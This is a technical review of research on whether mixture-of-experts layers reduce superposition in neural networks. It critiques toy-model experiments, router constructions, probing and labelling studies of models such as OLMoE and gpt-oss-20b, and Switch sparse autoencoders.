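The largest experiment on specialisation has 100 features and ten experts with ten dimensions each. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models with k-hot routers and another 100 with Xavier initialisation, a standard method that draws small random weights, giving 1,000 experts per method. They counted the features that each expert represents monosemantically, but gave no numerical cut-off for this. They also measured how often the router chose the expert when those features were active.

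| Monosemantic features in the expert | Experts, Xavier | Experts, k-hot | Usage when the features are active, Xavier | Usage when the features are active, k-hot | Usage when no others are active, Xavier | Usage when no others are active, k-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 387 | 382 | 17.9% | 23.9% | 67.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 138 | 227 | 30.3% | 46.6% | 95.7% | 100% |
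| 3 | 13 | 47 | 40.2% | 62.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 14.7% | 70.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | – | 74.8% | – | 100% |

Average usage is close to 10% for both methods, so the rises in the table are large. The association between routing and clean storage is also much stronger than chance. If experts stored features without regard to routing, an expert would occupy its monosemantic feature about 10% of the time, but in the k-hot models it always does.

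Most of the experts' storage is not monosemantic, however. Based on the counts in the table, experts average 0.71 monosemantic features each with Xavier initialisation and 1.01 with k-hot. Each expert has ten dimensions and a k-hot router assigns it ten features, so it could store all ten monosemantically, but on average it does so for only about one. Almost half of the Xavier experts and a third of the k-hot experts have no monosemantic features at all.

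Even fewer Xavier experts count as specialised under the full definition, which also requires occupancy. With k = 1, an input with one active feature always goes to the same expert, so an expert with one monosemantic feature is chosen for that feature either always or never. The average of 67.2% therefore means about 260 of the 387 experts in this row occupy their feature and 127 don't. That leaves at most 412 specialised experts out of 1,000.

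Chaudhari and colleagues also suggest that more specialised experts run less often on arbitrary inputs. In the Xavier models, average usage is 9.6% for experts with one or two monosemantic features, 8.4% for those with three and 1.4% for the only one with four, so the evidence for a decline comes from only 14 experts. In the k-hot models usage hardly varies, but a router that gives every expert ten equally frequent features would balance the load regardless of what the experts stored.

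The description of this experiment doesn't give the importance of the features, so it is unclear how disappointing an average of one monosemantic feature per expert is. Equal importance seems unlikely, because it put every feature in superposition in the other tests. Each k-hot model has about ten monosemantic features, all different because only one expert can hold each. If importance fell by 30% from each feature to the next, as it did elsewhere in the paper, the top ten features would carry 97% of the total importance, and the model's monosemantic features could be nearly all the ones that matter.

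The spread of the counts supports this reading. Suppose the same ten features become monosemantic in every k-hot model, and the starting router assigns all 100 features to the experts at random. The table below compares the counts expected under these assumptions with the reported counts. It also gives the usage expected from a k-hot router that never changes, at a density of 0.1. Neither calculation appears in the paper.

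| Monosemantic features | Experts, reported | Experts, random deal | Usage when all are active, reported | Usage, unchanged router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 335 | 331 | – | – |
| 1 | 382 | 408 | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 227 | 202 | 46.6% | 45.6% |
| 3 | 47 | 52 | 62.0% | 67% |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 70.3% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 74.8% | 92% |

The counts fit a random deal well. An expert without a monosemantic feature may simply be one that drew no important feature.

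For experts with one or two monosemantic features, which make up 609 of the 665 experts with any, the usage figures are within about one percentage point of what an unchanged router would produce at a density of 0.1. At a density of 0.9, the figure for one feature would be only about 11%. The match is evidence that the density was 0.1 and that training left the k-hot router mostly unchanged. For three or more features, the calculated values are higher than the reported ones. Sampling noise could contribute, since those rows cover 56 experts and three given features are all active on only one input in a thousand. But the reported figure is lower in every row, so noise may not be the whole explanation.

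An unchanged router would also explain why experts with enough room for all their assigned features don't keep them separate. At a density of 0.1, an average input has ten active features. When a k-hot router chooses an expert, about 2.4 of these belong to the expert's own group and 7.6 belong to other groups. Only this expert runs, so any feature it doesn't store is missing from the output. If some of the outside features are important, training strongly favors storing them in the expert too, which it can only do by sharing dimensions.

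## Could enough experts remove superposition altogether?

An expert doesn't need to share dimensions between features if it has one for every feature that could be active when the router picks it. In an appendix, Chaudhari and colleagues show that a layer with enough experts can meet this condition if the number of active features per input never exceeds some limit, a. So superposition is avoidable in principle, but when features are independent, as in the toy data, the construction needs an enormous number of experts.

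### One expert for each combination

The layer runs one expert per input, and each expert has *m* hidden dimensions, where *m* is at least *a*. Every set of *a* features has an expert that gives each feature in the set its own dimension, with length 1 and zero bias. So whichever features are active, at least one expert stores all of them and can reconstruct the input perfectly.

The router in the paper picks the expert whose set matches the active features exactly. This rule has to treat a value of 0.01 the same as a value of 1, which the toy model's linear router can't do. A linear router is enough, however. The paper doesn't include the following argument, but it is short. Let Sₑ be the set of features that expert e stores, and let the expert's score be the sum of their values:

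sₑ = Σ (over i in Sₑ) xᵢ

An expert that stores every active feature scores the sum of the whole input. An expert that lacks an active feature scores less, because the missing value is positive and no value is negative. The expert with the highest score therefore always stores all the active features. For example, if feature 3 has the value 0.2 and feature 7 has the value 0.9, the expert for features 3 and 7 scores 1.1, while the expert for features 7 and 8 scores 0.9. When fewer than *a* features are active, several experts tie for the highest score, but any of them can be used because each stores all the active features.

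When features are independent, any number of them can be active at once. With 100 features and a density of 0.01, the average input has one active feature, but about 8% of inputs have more than two. For those inputs, the router in a layer built for a = 2 picks the expert for the two largest features, and the layer drops the rest. With three active features, the expected squared error is 1/10, compared with 1 for an output of zero, so the layer degrades gradually when an input has more than two active features.

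Chaudhari and colleagues also claim that the routed model computes the same function as any given dense model on inputs within the limit. This is not quite right, because the routed model returns its input unchanged, whereas a dense model with superposition often makes errors, for example when both features in an antipodal pair are active. The construction proves that perfect reconstruction without superposition is possible, which is more useful than matching a dense model's errors.

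### The number of experts

With 100 features and experts that have exactly *a* dimensions each, the layer needs one expert for each set of *a* features. That is 4,950 experts for *a* = 2 and 75,287,520 for *a* = 5. The layer with *a* = 5 would have about 376 million hidden dimensions in total, although a dense layer could store all 100 features separately in 100 dimensions.

The paper gives the number of experts as n-choose-m, the number of ways to pick m features out of n, where m is the number of dimensions in each expert. This is correct only if m equals a, the maximum number of features active at once. With 100 features, ten-dimensional experts and at most two active features, n-choose-m is about 17 trillion, but 4,950 experts are enough because there are only 4,950 pairs of features.

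Far fewer experts are enough, because an expert with ten dimensions can store ten features and so handle 45 pairs. The problem is then to find the smallest covering design, which is a collection of ten-feature sets that includes every pair at least once. The website *Covering Designs* lists good ones for many sizes, but only for fewer than 100 points (here, features), so this case is just outside its range.

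Each feature has to share an expert with each of the other 99 features, and an expert that stores it has room for only nine of them, so each feature has to appear in at least 11 experts. The 100 features therefore need at least 1,100 places, or 110 experts with ten places each. A layer with exactly 110 experts would have to put every pair of features together exactly once. This arrangement is called an affine plane of order ten, and a computer search has ruled it out, so the layer needs at least 111 experts.

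A layer with 130 experts does work. The features are arranged in a 10 × 10 grid with coordinates (u, v) from 1 to 10. Each row and each column has its own expert, and so does each line v = tu + c, where t runs from 1 to 10, c runs from 0 to 10, and the arithmetic is modulo 11 (so 12 counts as 1). Any two features share a row, a column or one of these lines, and no expert has more than ten features.

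The table compares different expert sizes for a = 2. As before, the router uses 100 multiplications per expert, and each active dimension uses 200. Similar arrangements that replace single features with small groups of features reach the minimum number of experts for 20 and 50 dimensions.

| Dimensions per expert | Experts needed | Total dimensions | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 9,900 | 495,400 |
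| 10 | 111 to 130 | 1,110 to 1,300 | 13,100 to 15,000 |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 7,000 |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 10,600 |
| 100 (dense, no router) | 1 | 100 | 20,000 |

Routing reduces the number of active dimensions here, but it always increases the total number. It also saves computation if the experts aren't too small. With two dimensions per expert, the router alone takes about 25 times as much computation as the dense layer that would make routing unnecessary.

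An expert with m dimensions has room for at most m orthogonal directions, so E experts can store at most E·m features without overlap, whatever the routing scheme. The models in the 100-feature comparison have 20 dimensions in total, so without superposition they would have to leave out at least 80 features. This is one reason to be cautious about treating their low superposition as a gain, given that they also had higher losses than the dense model.

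### Running several experts at once

The number of experts grows so quickly because a single expert has to handle everything that is active. With k = a, 100 experts with one dimension each are enough to reach any accuracy short of perfect.

Suppose expert i stores only feature i, and its score is εxᵢ for a small positive ε. The router then picks the k largest features, which include all the active ones. Because the scores are tiny, the gate weights are nearly equal. Giving each feature's vector a squared length of k offsets the averaging, so the output is close to xᵢ. With ε = 0.01, the gate weights distort the values by at most about 1%.

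For a = 5, this layer has 100 dimensions instead of 376 million. The router can still select any of the 75,287,520 combinations by combining five experts, so the layer doesn't need a separate expert for each combination. This is a strong argument for using many small experts and a larger k.

However, the router now has 100 scores, each a clean copy of one feature. It amounts to a 100-dimensional layer without superposition, and the experts add little. The router accounts for 10,000 of the model's 11,000 multiplications per input.

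### Features that come in groups

With k = 1, routing works poorly for independent features because any two of them can occur together. Knowing that feature 1 is active doesn't help predict which other features the expert will need, so the layer has to store feature 1 repeatedly, alongside different features each time. Elhage and colleagues therefore limited their argument to sparsity that is "organized in certain ways".

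The opposite case is easy to construct. Suppose 20 features form four groups of five, and only one group is active on any input. Each group has an expert with five dimensions, whose score is the sum of the group's values. Only the active group's expert scores above zero, so the router picks it, and it can reconstruct all five features even if they are all active. The layer has zero loss and no superposition, and it stores each feature only once.

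Now suppose the same 20 features are independent and each is active a quarter of the time. The average input still has five active features, but they are usually spread over several groups. Even a router that always picked the group with the most active features would recover only about 2.3 active features on average (a binomial calculation).

Grouping makes it easier to store features without superposition, but it also reduces the loss that superposition causes. Two groups that are never active together can share five dimensions as antipodal pairs, with the first group stored along the five axes and the second in the opposite directions. The ReLU then removes all the interference between them. Each of the following models therefore has zero loss on the grouped data.

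| Model | Total dimensions | Active dimensions | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 10 | 10 | Antipodal pairs |
| 2 experts, m = 5, k = 1 | 10 | 5 | Antipodal pairs |
| Dense | 20 | 20 | One dimension per feature |
| 4 experts, m = 5, k = 1 | 20 | 5 | One dimension per feature |

A dense model can't reach zero loss with fewer than ten dimensions. Perfect reconstruction requires every pair of the 20 directions to have a dot product of zero or less, and m dimensions allow at most 2m such directions. With five dimensions, a dense model can reconstruct only two of the groups without error.

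The dense and routed models in the table have the same amount of superposition when their total dimensions are equal, and routing only reduces the number of active dimensions. When their active dimensions are equal instead, routing makes perfect reconstruction possible. The argument for using experts to remove superposition is therefore that they allow more total dimensions without running them all, which is close to what Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022.

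Zero loss doesn't guarantee that the experts are free of superposition either. In the model with four experts, the first expert could also store the second group in directions opposite to the first group's. It never receives inputs from the second group, and the negative leaks do no harm, so removing the extra directions wouldn't lower the reconstruction error.

### Can a router find the groups?

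The published toy model is poorly suited to learning the groups, because with k = 1 its router gets no gradient from reconstruction error. If each group's features are always active at equal strength, and the router's starting weights are independent random draws, each group goes to one of the four experts at random. The chance that all four groups get different experts is then 4!/4⁴, or about 9%. A load-balancing penalty could raise this chance by moving inputs away from busy experts, but an even split that sends inputs from the same group to different experts can also satisfy the penalty.

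Other kinds of routed models can learn such structure. In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied a classification problem with K clusters. Each input is a collection of vectors. One marks the input's cluster, another carries the label in a direction specific to that cluster, a third is a distractor that looks like the label signal of a different cluster, and any others are random noise. A model has to use the cluster marker to tell the label signal from the distractor.

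They proved that a model can't do this if it processes each vector separately and adds up the results. When the label and the distractor follow the same distribution, such a model gets at least one input in eight wrong. The marker can only add a fixed amount to the total, but it needs to change which of the other vectors counts. A router can make that change by sending each cluster to an expert that responds to the right signal.

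Chen and colleagues also proved that gradient descent finds this solution, given enough data and somewhat more experts than clusters. The router's weights start at zero, and random noise in its scores spreads inputs almost evenly across the experts. During this stage, small differences in the experts' starting weights make them specialise in different clusters. The router then learns which expert is good at which cluster. The order seems to be reversed in the toy model of Chaudhari and colleagues, where the experts adapt to the router's starting weights. Unlike that model, Chen and colleagues' model doesn't rescale the gate weight, so its router gets a gradient even with a single active expert.

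In experiments with four clusters and eight experts, the routed model classified 99.5% of test inputs correctly, compared with 79.5% for a single network with the same total number of neurons. Making the single network four times larger didn't help. In one run, the router began by sending about 2,000 inputs to each expert and ended by sending each cluster to its own expert. This divided the data perfectly, though it left four experts unused, which is a failure by the usual standard of load balancing.

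It also mattered that the experts were nonlinear. Linear experts could in principle solve the problem exactly, but after training they reached only 93% accuracy, and the router still mixed the clusters. Chen and colleagues measured this mixing with an entropy that is 0 when each expert receives inputs from a single cluster and about 1.39 when the four clusters are evenly mixed. The entropy was 1.30 with linear experts and 0.10 with nonlinear ones.

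Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence on the data with real images. Four experts did no better than one network at recognising the objects in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures (for the largest architecture, 95.3% against 95.5%). On detecting whether a picture had been rotated, the experts raised accuracy from 88.2% to 92.6%. They attribute the gain to clusters in the rotation task, since different kinds of object need different cues for rotation. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't have known clusters to check it against, as they did in the synthetic data.

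*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) later extended the result to a related setting, proving that once the experts have specialised, a single gradient step is enough for the router to send each cluster to a suitable expert with high probability. Chaudhari and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Nishanth Dikkala and others as evidence that learned routers can discover clusters. But Nielsen warns in *Tight Clusters Make Specialized Experts* (2025) that clusters may be impossible to identify in high dimensions, so that the router matches inputs to experts badly. Nielsen's remedy is to give more weight to the input dimensions along which an expert's cluster is tight.

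These results measure which inputs reach an expert and how well the model classifies them, but not how the expert stores features. They therefore support only the first half of the argument for less superposition.

### What correlation does to storage

Features in the same group are correlated, and correlation changes how even a dense model stores them. Elhage and colleagues trained dense models on features that always switched on together and on features that never did. The models tended to store features that switched on together orthogonally, and those that never did with negative interference. In a larger model with two sets of correlated features, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, although the model as a whole was in superposition. They called this a "local almost-orthogonal basis". The dense solution for the grouped data above is a simple example, because it stores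 features from the same group on separate axes and features from different groups in antipodal pairs. A dense model can therefore achieve some of the separation that experts are supposed to provide.

When two correlated features a and b had to share one dimension, however, the model stored their combination (a + b)/√2 and dropped the difference between them. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, very sparse features formed a hexagon with correlated features side by side. As the features became denser, each pair collapsed into a single direction.

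Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlap of this kind can be useful. Suppose two features always have the same value x, and a model stores both in one dimension with weights W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. The hidden value is √2x, and the output is x for each feature. Half of each output comes from the feature itself and half from interference, so removing the interference would make the reconstruction worse.

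The toy model's measures of superposition conflict in this example. Each feature has an interference score and a dimensionality of 1/2, which suggests overlap. But the squared Frobenius norm of W is 1, so the number of features per dimension is also 1, the value that Chaudhari and colleagues mark as monosemantic. Any linear model that stores only the m strongest patterns of correlation in its data also has one feature per dimension, because its squared Frobenius norm is exactly m. With correlated data, a value of 1 could therefore mean that every feature has its own dimension or that all of them overlap.

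To see whether models with a ReLU use this strategy, Prieto and colleagues trained them on 12 features correlated in a circular pattern, like the months of the year. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the model arranged the features in a circle and used their interference constructively. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. They also trained models on the presence or absence of 10,000 common words in passages from Wikipedia. When the model had 200 dimensions, related words clustered together, so that "December", for example, helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when training also penalised large weights.

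These findings complicate the prediction for experts, since the result should depend on how large each expert is relative to the group of correlated features the router sends it. If the expert has a dimension for each feature, it can store them separately, as in the example with four groups. If it has fewer, correlation favors overlapping them, and dividing a layer into many small experts makes such a shortage more likely. But neither Elhage and colleagues nor Prieto and colleagues trained a model with a router, and Chaudhari and colleagues used only independent features, so none of their experiments tests this.

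## Do trained networks behave as the toy model predicts?

The toy experiments suggest that in trained language models, neurons inside experts should share features less than neurons in dense layers do, and less still when a model runs a smaller fraction of its experts. Different experts should also hold separable sets of features. Researchers don't have a list of a language model's features, so they have to test these predictions with substitutes, such as concepts they choose themselves or features that a second network extracts.

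### Finding a concept in one neuron

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee tested the first prediction on 12 language models using k-sparse probing. A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's activations to tell whether a token has some property, such as being part of a LaTeX formula. A k-sparse probe can use only k neurons (this k is unrelated to the one in top-k routing). Here it is a logistic regression on the k neurons whose average activation differs most between tokens with and without the property. The property is concentrated in one neuron if a probe using that neuron alone does as well as one using 64, and spread across many if the score climbs as k grows.

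The probes covered 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, computer code and ordinary text. They were scored by F1, which is 1 when a probe finds every token with the concept and raises no false alarms. In the mixture-of-experts models, probes that used a single neuron often scored close to 1. Probes on the dense models scored lower, with the largest gap when they used only one neuron, and they scored poorly on some concepts.

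Most of these comparisons match models on active parameters, so the mixture-of-experts model is much larger in total. One comparison uses models of about the same total size. OLMoE-1B-7B has about seven billion parameters and uses about one billion per token, while the dense OLMo-7B uses all seven billion for each token. OLMoE still did much better. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, rather than capacity, is the main reason for the difference. This comparison is the closest to the toy comparison at equal total dimensions, although it uses only one pair of models.

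The scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored higher than its dense counterparts but noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. These two models come from different companies and differ in much more than routing, so the trend is weak evidence at best that sparser routing raises the scores.

### How filtering and selection help the experts' scores

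Herbst and colleagues probed each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, and they acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter. If a neuron responds to both city names and dates, but the router never sends dates to that expert, the neuron will look in the probe like a clean detector for city names, even though its weights serve two concepts. The toy model's interference score has the opposite bias because it counts overlaps between features that never reach the expert together, so a good probe score doesn't imply a low interference score.

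The filter can also raise a score without any help from the neurons. Each concept starts with 5,000 tokens, half of which have the concept, and the paper mentions no rebalancing after the filter. If an expert receives 40% of the tokens with the concept and 5% of those without it, 89% of its sample has the concept. A probe that always answers "yes" then has an F1 of 0.94. On the dense model's balanced sample, the same useless probe would get 0.67. (This example and the next one are not from the paper.)

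A separate problem is that the reported score for each concept comes from the best expert in the whole model. OLMoE has 16 layers with 64 experts each, so each score is the best of 1,024 candidates, compared with one candidate per layer in a dense model. This is a sensible way to find the cleanest representation anywhere in the network, but the best score is weak evidence about a typical expert.

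The highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate the true accuracy. Suppose every probe has a true accuracy of 90% and makes independent errors. The tests use a quarter of the tokens, which is 1,250 for a dense model but about 156 for an OLMoE expert that receives an eighth of them. The best of 1,024 experts would then appear to be about 97% accurate, and the best of 32 dense layers about 92%. This assumes that the expert was chosen using the test scores, and the paper describes no separate data for choosing it. Mixtral has 8 experts per layer and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128, so this effect would also help produce the trend with sparser routing.

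Finally, the probes show that one neuron is enough to detect a concept, but that neuron may also respond to other things. The results point in the direction the toy model predicts. However, the size of the advantage is hard to judge without giving dense models the same filtering and the same number of chances.

### Unrelated features in the same expert

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde argue that an expert serves a collection of fine-grained features from unrelated subjects. They call this the superposed specialisation hypothesis. It differs from the common assumption that each expert handles one subject, such as medicine or law.

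To test whether each expert handles a single subject, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features out of tens of thousands. For each expert, they picked the 20 features that contributed most to its being chosen. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert handled a single subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. On average they fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Features picked at random would cover about 16.6, so the experts have some coherence, but not much.

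The exact count depends on how finely the clusters divide the subjects, since a broad subject like medicine could fill several of the 50 clusters. In another test, which doesn't have this weakness, they ran gpt-oss-20b on text from 16 sources, including GitHub and ArXiv, and found that most experts received text from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the total. In one of their examples, an expert responds to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

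Lasy and colleagues explain such combinations with an argument from the dense toy model, where features that share dimensions interfere only when they are active together. Suppose two features each occur on 1% of tokens. If they belong to the same subject, and half of the tokens with one also have the other, they occur together on 0.5% of tokens. If they are independent, they occur together on 0.01%. If one occurs only in C code and the other only in recipes, they almost never occur together, so an antipodal pair can store both with almost no error. An expert with too few dimensions therefore does better with features from several unrelated subjects than with many from one.

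They also suggest that load balancing contributes. A small training batch covers few subjects, but the balancing penalty still pushes the router to use every expert, so the router has to split each subject among experts. This argument seems weaker for OLMoE, which was trained on batches of four million tokens, unless the penalty was calculated over smaller pieces of each batch.

Lasy and colleagues say this doesn't contradict the toy result that experts have less superposition, because they studied the router's decisions, while Chaudhari and colleagues measured the experts' weights. An expert with five dimensions could store five unrelated features without superposition.

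The two findings are compatible, but the explanation for the second is hard to reconcile with the first. Combining unrelated features helps avoid collisions only if the features in an expert overlap. If each feature had its own dimension, related features would work just as well. So if Lasy and colleagues are right about the cause, experts should still contain a good deal of superposition. The earlier two-expert model with grouped features, which stored its groups as antipodal pairs, shows how this could work. *RouterInterp* doesn't measure overlap inside experts, so it can't show whether trained models do this.

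OLMoE runs eight experts per token and gpt-oss-20b runs four, so related features can be in different experts and still be available together. This is impossible in the toy experiments with k = 1, so they are a poor guide to which features will share an expert in a language model.

### Can a short label describe an expert?

Herbst and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion, that experts specialise in narrow tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They had a language model label each expert from the 20 passages in which its output was strongest. When a second model used the labels to recognise passages on which each expert was active, most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

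Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method to a broader sample of text, and the average score was 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. These scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones, because half the passages were positive in the original test and 15% were in the new one. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 on the original test and 0.26 on the new one. Still, the original labels and test passages both came from passages where the expert responded most strongly, so a label could describe one of the expert's functions accurately and miss the others.

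A causal test in *The Expert Strikes Back* gives better support to the labels. On prompts written to match its label, an expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. The result highlighted in the paper's summary is weaker evidence. When the prompt was meant for a different expert, experts did not run at all in 80% of cases. But OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts per token, so an expert picked at random would be inactive 87.5% of the time if the layer used its experts evenly.

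Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, doubt that people can interpret experts this way at all. Their starting point is that the router is linear. If h and h′ are two hidden states (the vectors that a language model computes for tokens as it processes them), then

‖Wʳh − Wʳh′‖ ≤ ‖Wʳ‖ ‖h − h′‖

so similar hidden states must get similar scores. They derived a tighter version that concentrates on the directions in which hidden states vary most, and checked the relationship in five models. The reverse isn't true, since very different hidden states can also get similar scores.

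The toy router obeys the same inequality, but its input is the list of features itself, so two inputs are close only if they have similar features. A trained router's input is a hidden state in which many features may already be in superposition. Predicting which experts it will select requires knowing how the model has arranged those features. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that understanding expert specialisation is "at least as hard" as understanding the geometry of hidden states, which is unsolved for dense models too.

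They took many different models' solutions to 30 competition maths problems and recorded which experts three mixture-of-experts models used to process them. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the work. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared about 60% of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. Two random sets that each contain three quarters of the experts would overlap by the same amount, so 60% is not necessarily a large overlap. But the comparison suggests that who wrote a solution affects routing about as much as which problem it solves.

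Routing also depends on whether the model is processing a prompt or generating a response. In the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost the same experts while the model processed them. The routing patterns diverged once the model began to answer the question. Labels based only on existing text may therefore miss what an expert does while the model generates an answer. These findings do not refute the prediction that experts hold separable features, because the features could be separable even if nobody can sensibly name each expert's set.

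### Routers that learn along with their experts

In the toy model with k = 1, the published equations give the router no gradient from reconstruction error. Ahrac and colleagues show what such a router would be missing. When a language model sends a hidden state x to expert i, the gradients for the router's row rᵢ and for the input weights w of each neuron in the expert are

∇rᵢ = γᵢx

∇w = δx

where γᵢ and δ are single numbers. Both gradients point along x, so the router's row and the expert's weights build up from the same inputs. An expert that is useful on certain inputs can then attract more inputs like them. For the toy router, γᵢ would be zero without a balancing penalty, and only the experts would adapt.

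As expected, in three trained models, the higher an expert's router score for a token, the more strongly its neurons tended to respond. Ahrac and colleagues also removed the part of an expert's input that lies along its router row, without changing which experts ran. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical comparison direction. The expert therefore seems to compute with the same information the router uses to select it.

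They then replaced the learned router with a simple rule. They kept a running average of the hidden states each expert had received and sent new tokens to the experts with the most similar averages. In a model with one billion parameters, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was only 2.6% higher than with a learned router. A useful router apparently doesn't need to be trained by gradient descent, as long as it can adjust to its experts in some other way.

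Ahrac and colleagues also claim that load-balancing losses break this coupling. In two otherwise matched models, the loss made the router's rows nearly three times as similar to one another. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding the same vector to every row can make the rows much more similar without changing the softmax or the choice of experts. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a similarity of 0.8, but the difference between their scores stays the same. The model with the balancing loss also had only slightly higher perplexity (15.09 against 15.01), and OLMoE, which shows the coupling, was trained with such a loss.

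### Experts that learn the same feature

The Switch sparse autoencoder is the closest thing to the toy model that researchers have trained on real activations. Mudide, Engels and colleagues divided a sparse autoencoder into experts and trained it on activations from GPT-2, a small language model, in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A router sends each activation vector to one expert, as in the toy model with k = 1. Unlike the toy model, the Switch autoencoder doesn't rescale the gate weight, so its router gets a gradient.

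The Switch autoencoder also works in the opposite direction from the toy model, expanding 768 dimensions into 24,576 or more candidate features. It therefore can't show how much superposition experts use, but it can show whether they learn the same features.

Mudide and colleagues looked for duplicate features by counting those whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of another feature. An ordinary sparse autoencoder had almost none, but in autoencoders with experts they made up 5% to 10% of features. In a model with 16 experts, every pair of experts was also more similar than random blocks of features from an ordinary autoencoder, although some experts were fairly distinct. The features therefore divide into separate sets only approximately, at best.

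Mudide and colleagues argue that duplication arises because no division of the features into groups keeps all co-occurring features together, which is also why the toy model needed so many experts for independent features. The duplication in GPT-2 is far milder. This could mean that real features come in groups to some extent, or that the autoencoder has some error instead of duplicating more features. Mudide and colleagues also suspect that the duplicates are mostly frequent features, which would fit the toy calculation in which a second copy was worthwhile only for the most important features.

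The loss of accuracy also matches the toy model. With the same total number of features, the Switch autoencoder reconstructed activations worse than an ordinary one, though sometimes only slightly. At one layer of GPT-2, a Switch autoencoder with eight experts explained 98.7% of the variance, and the ordinary one explained 98.9%. When both used the same amount of computation per input, the Switch autoencoder could have many more features and reconstructed activations better.
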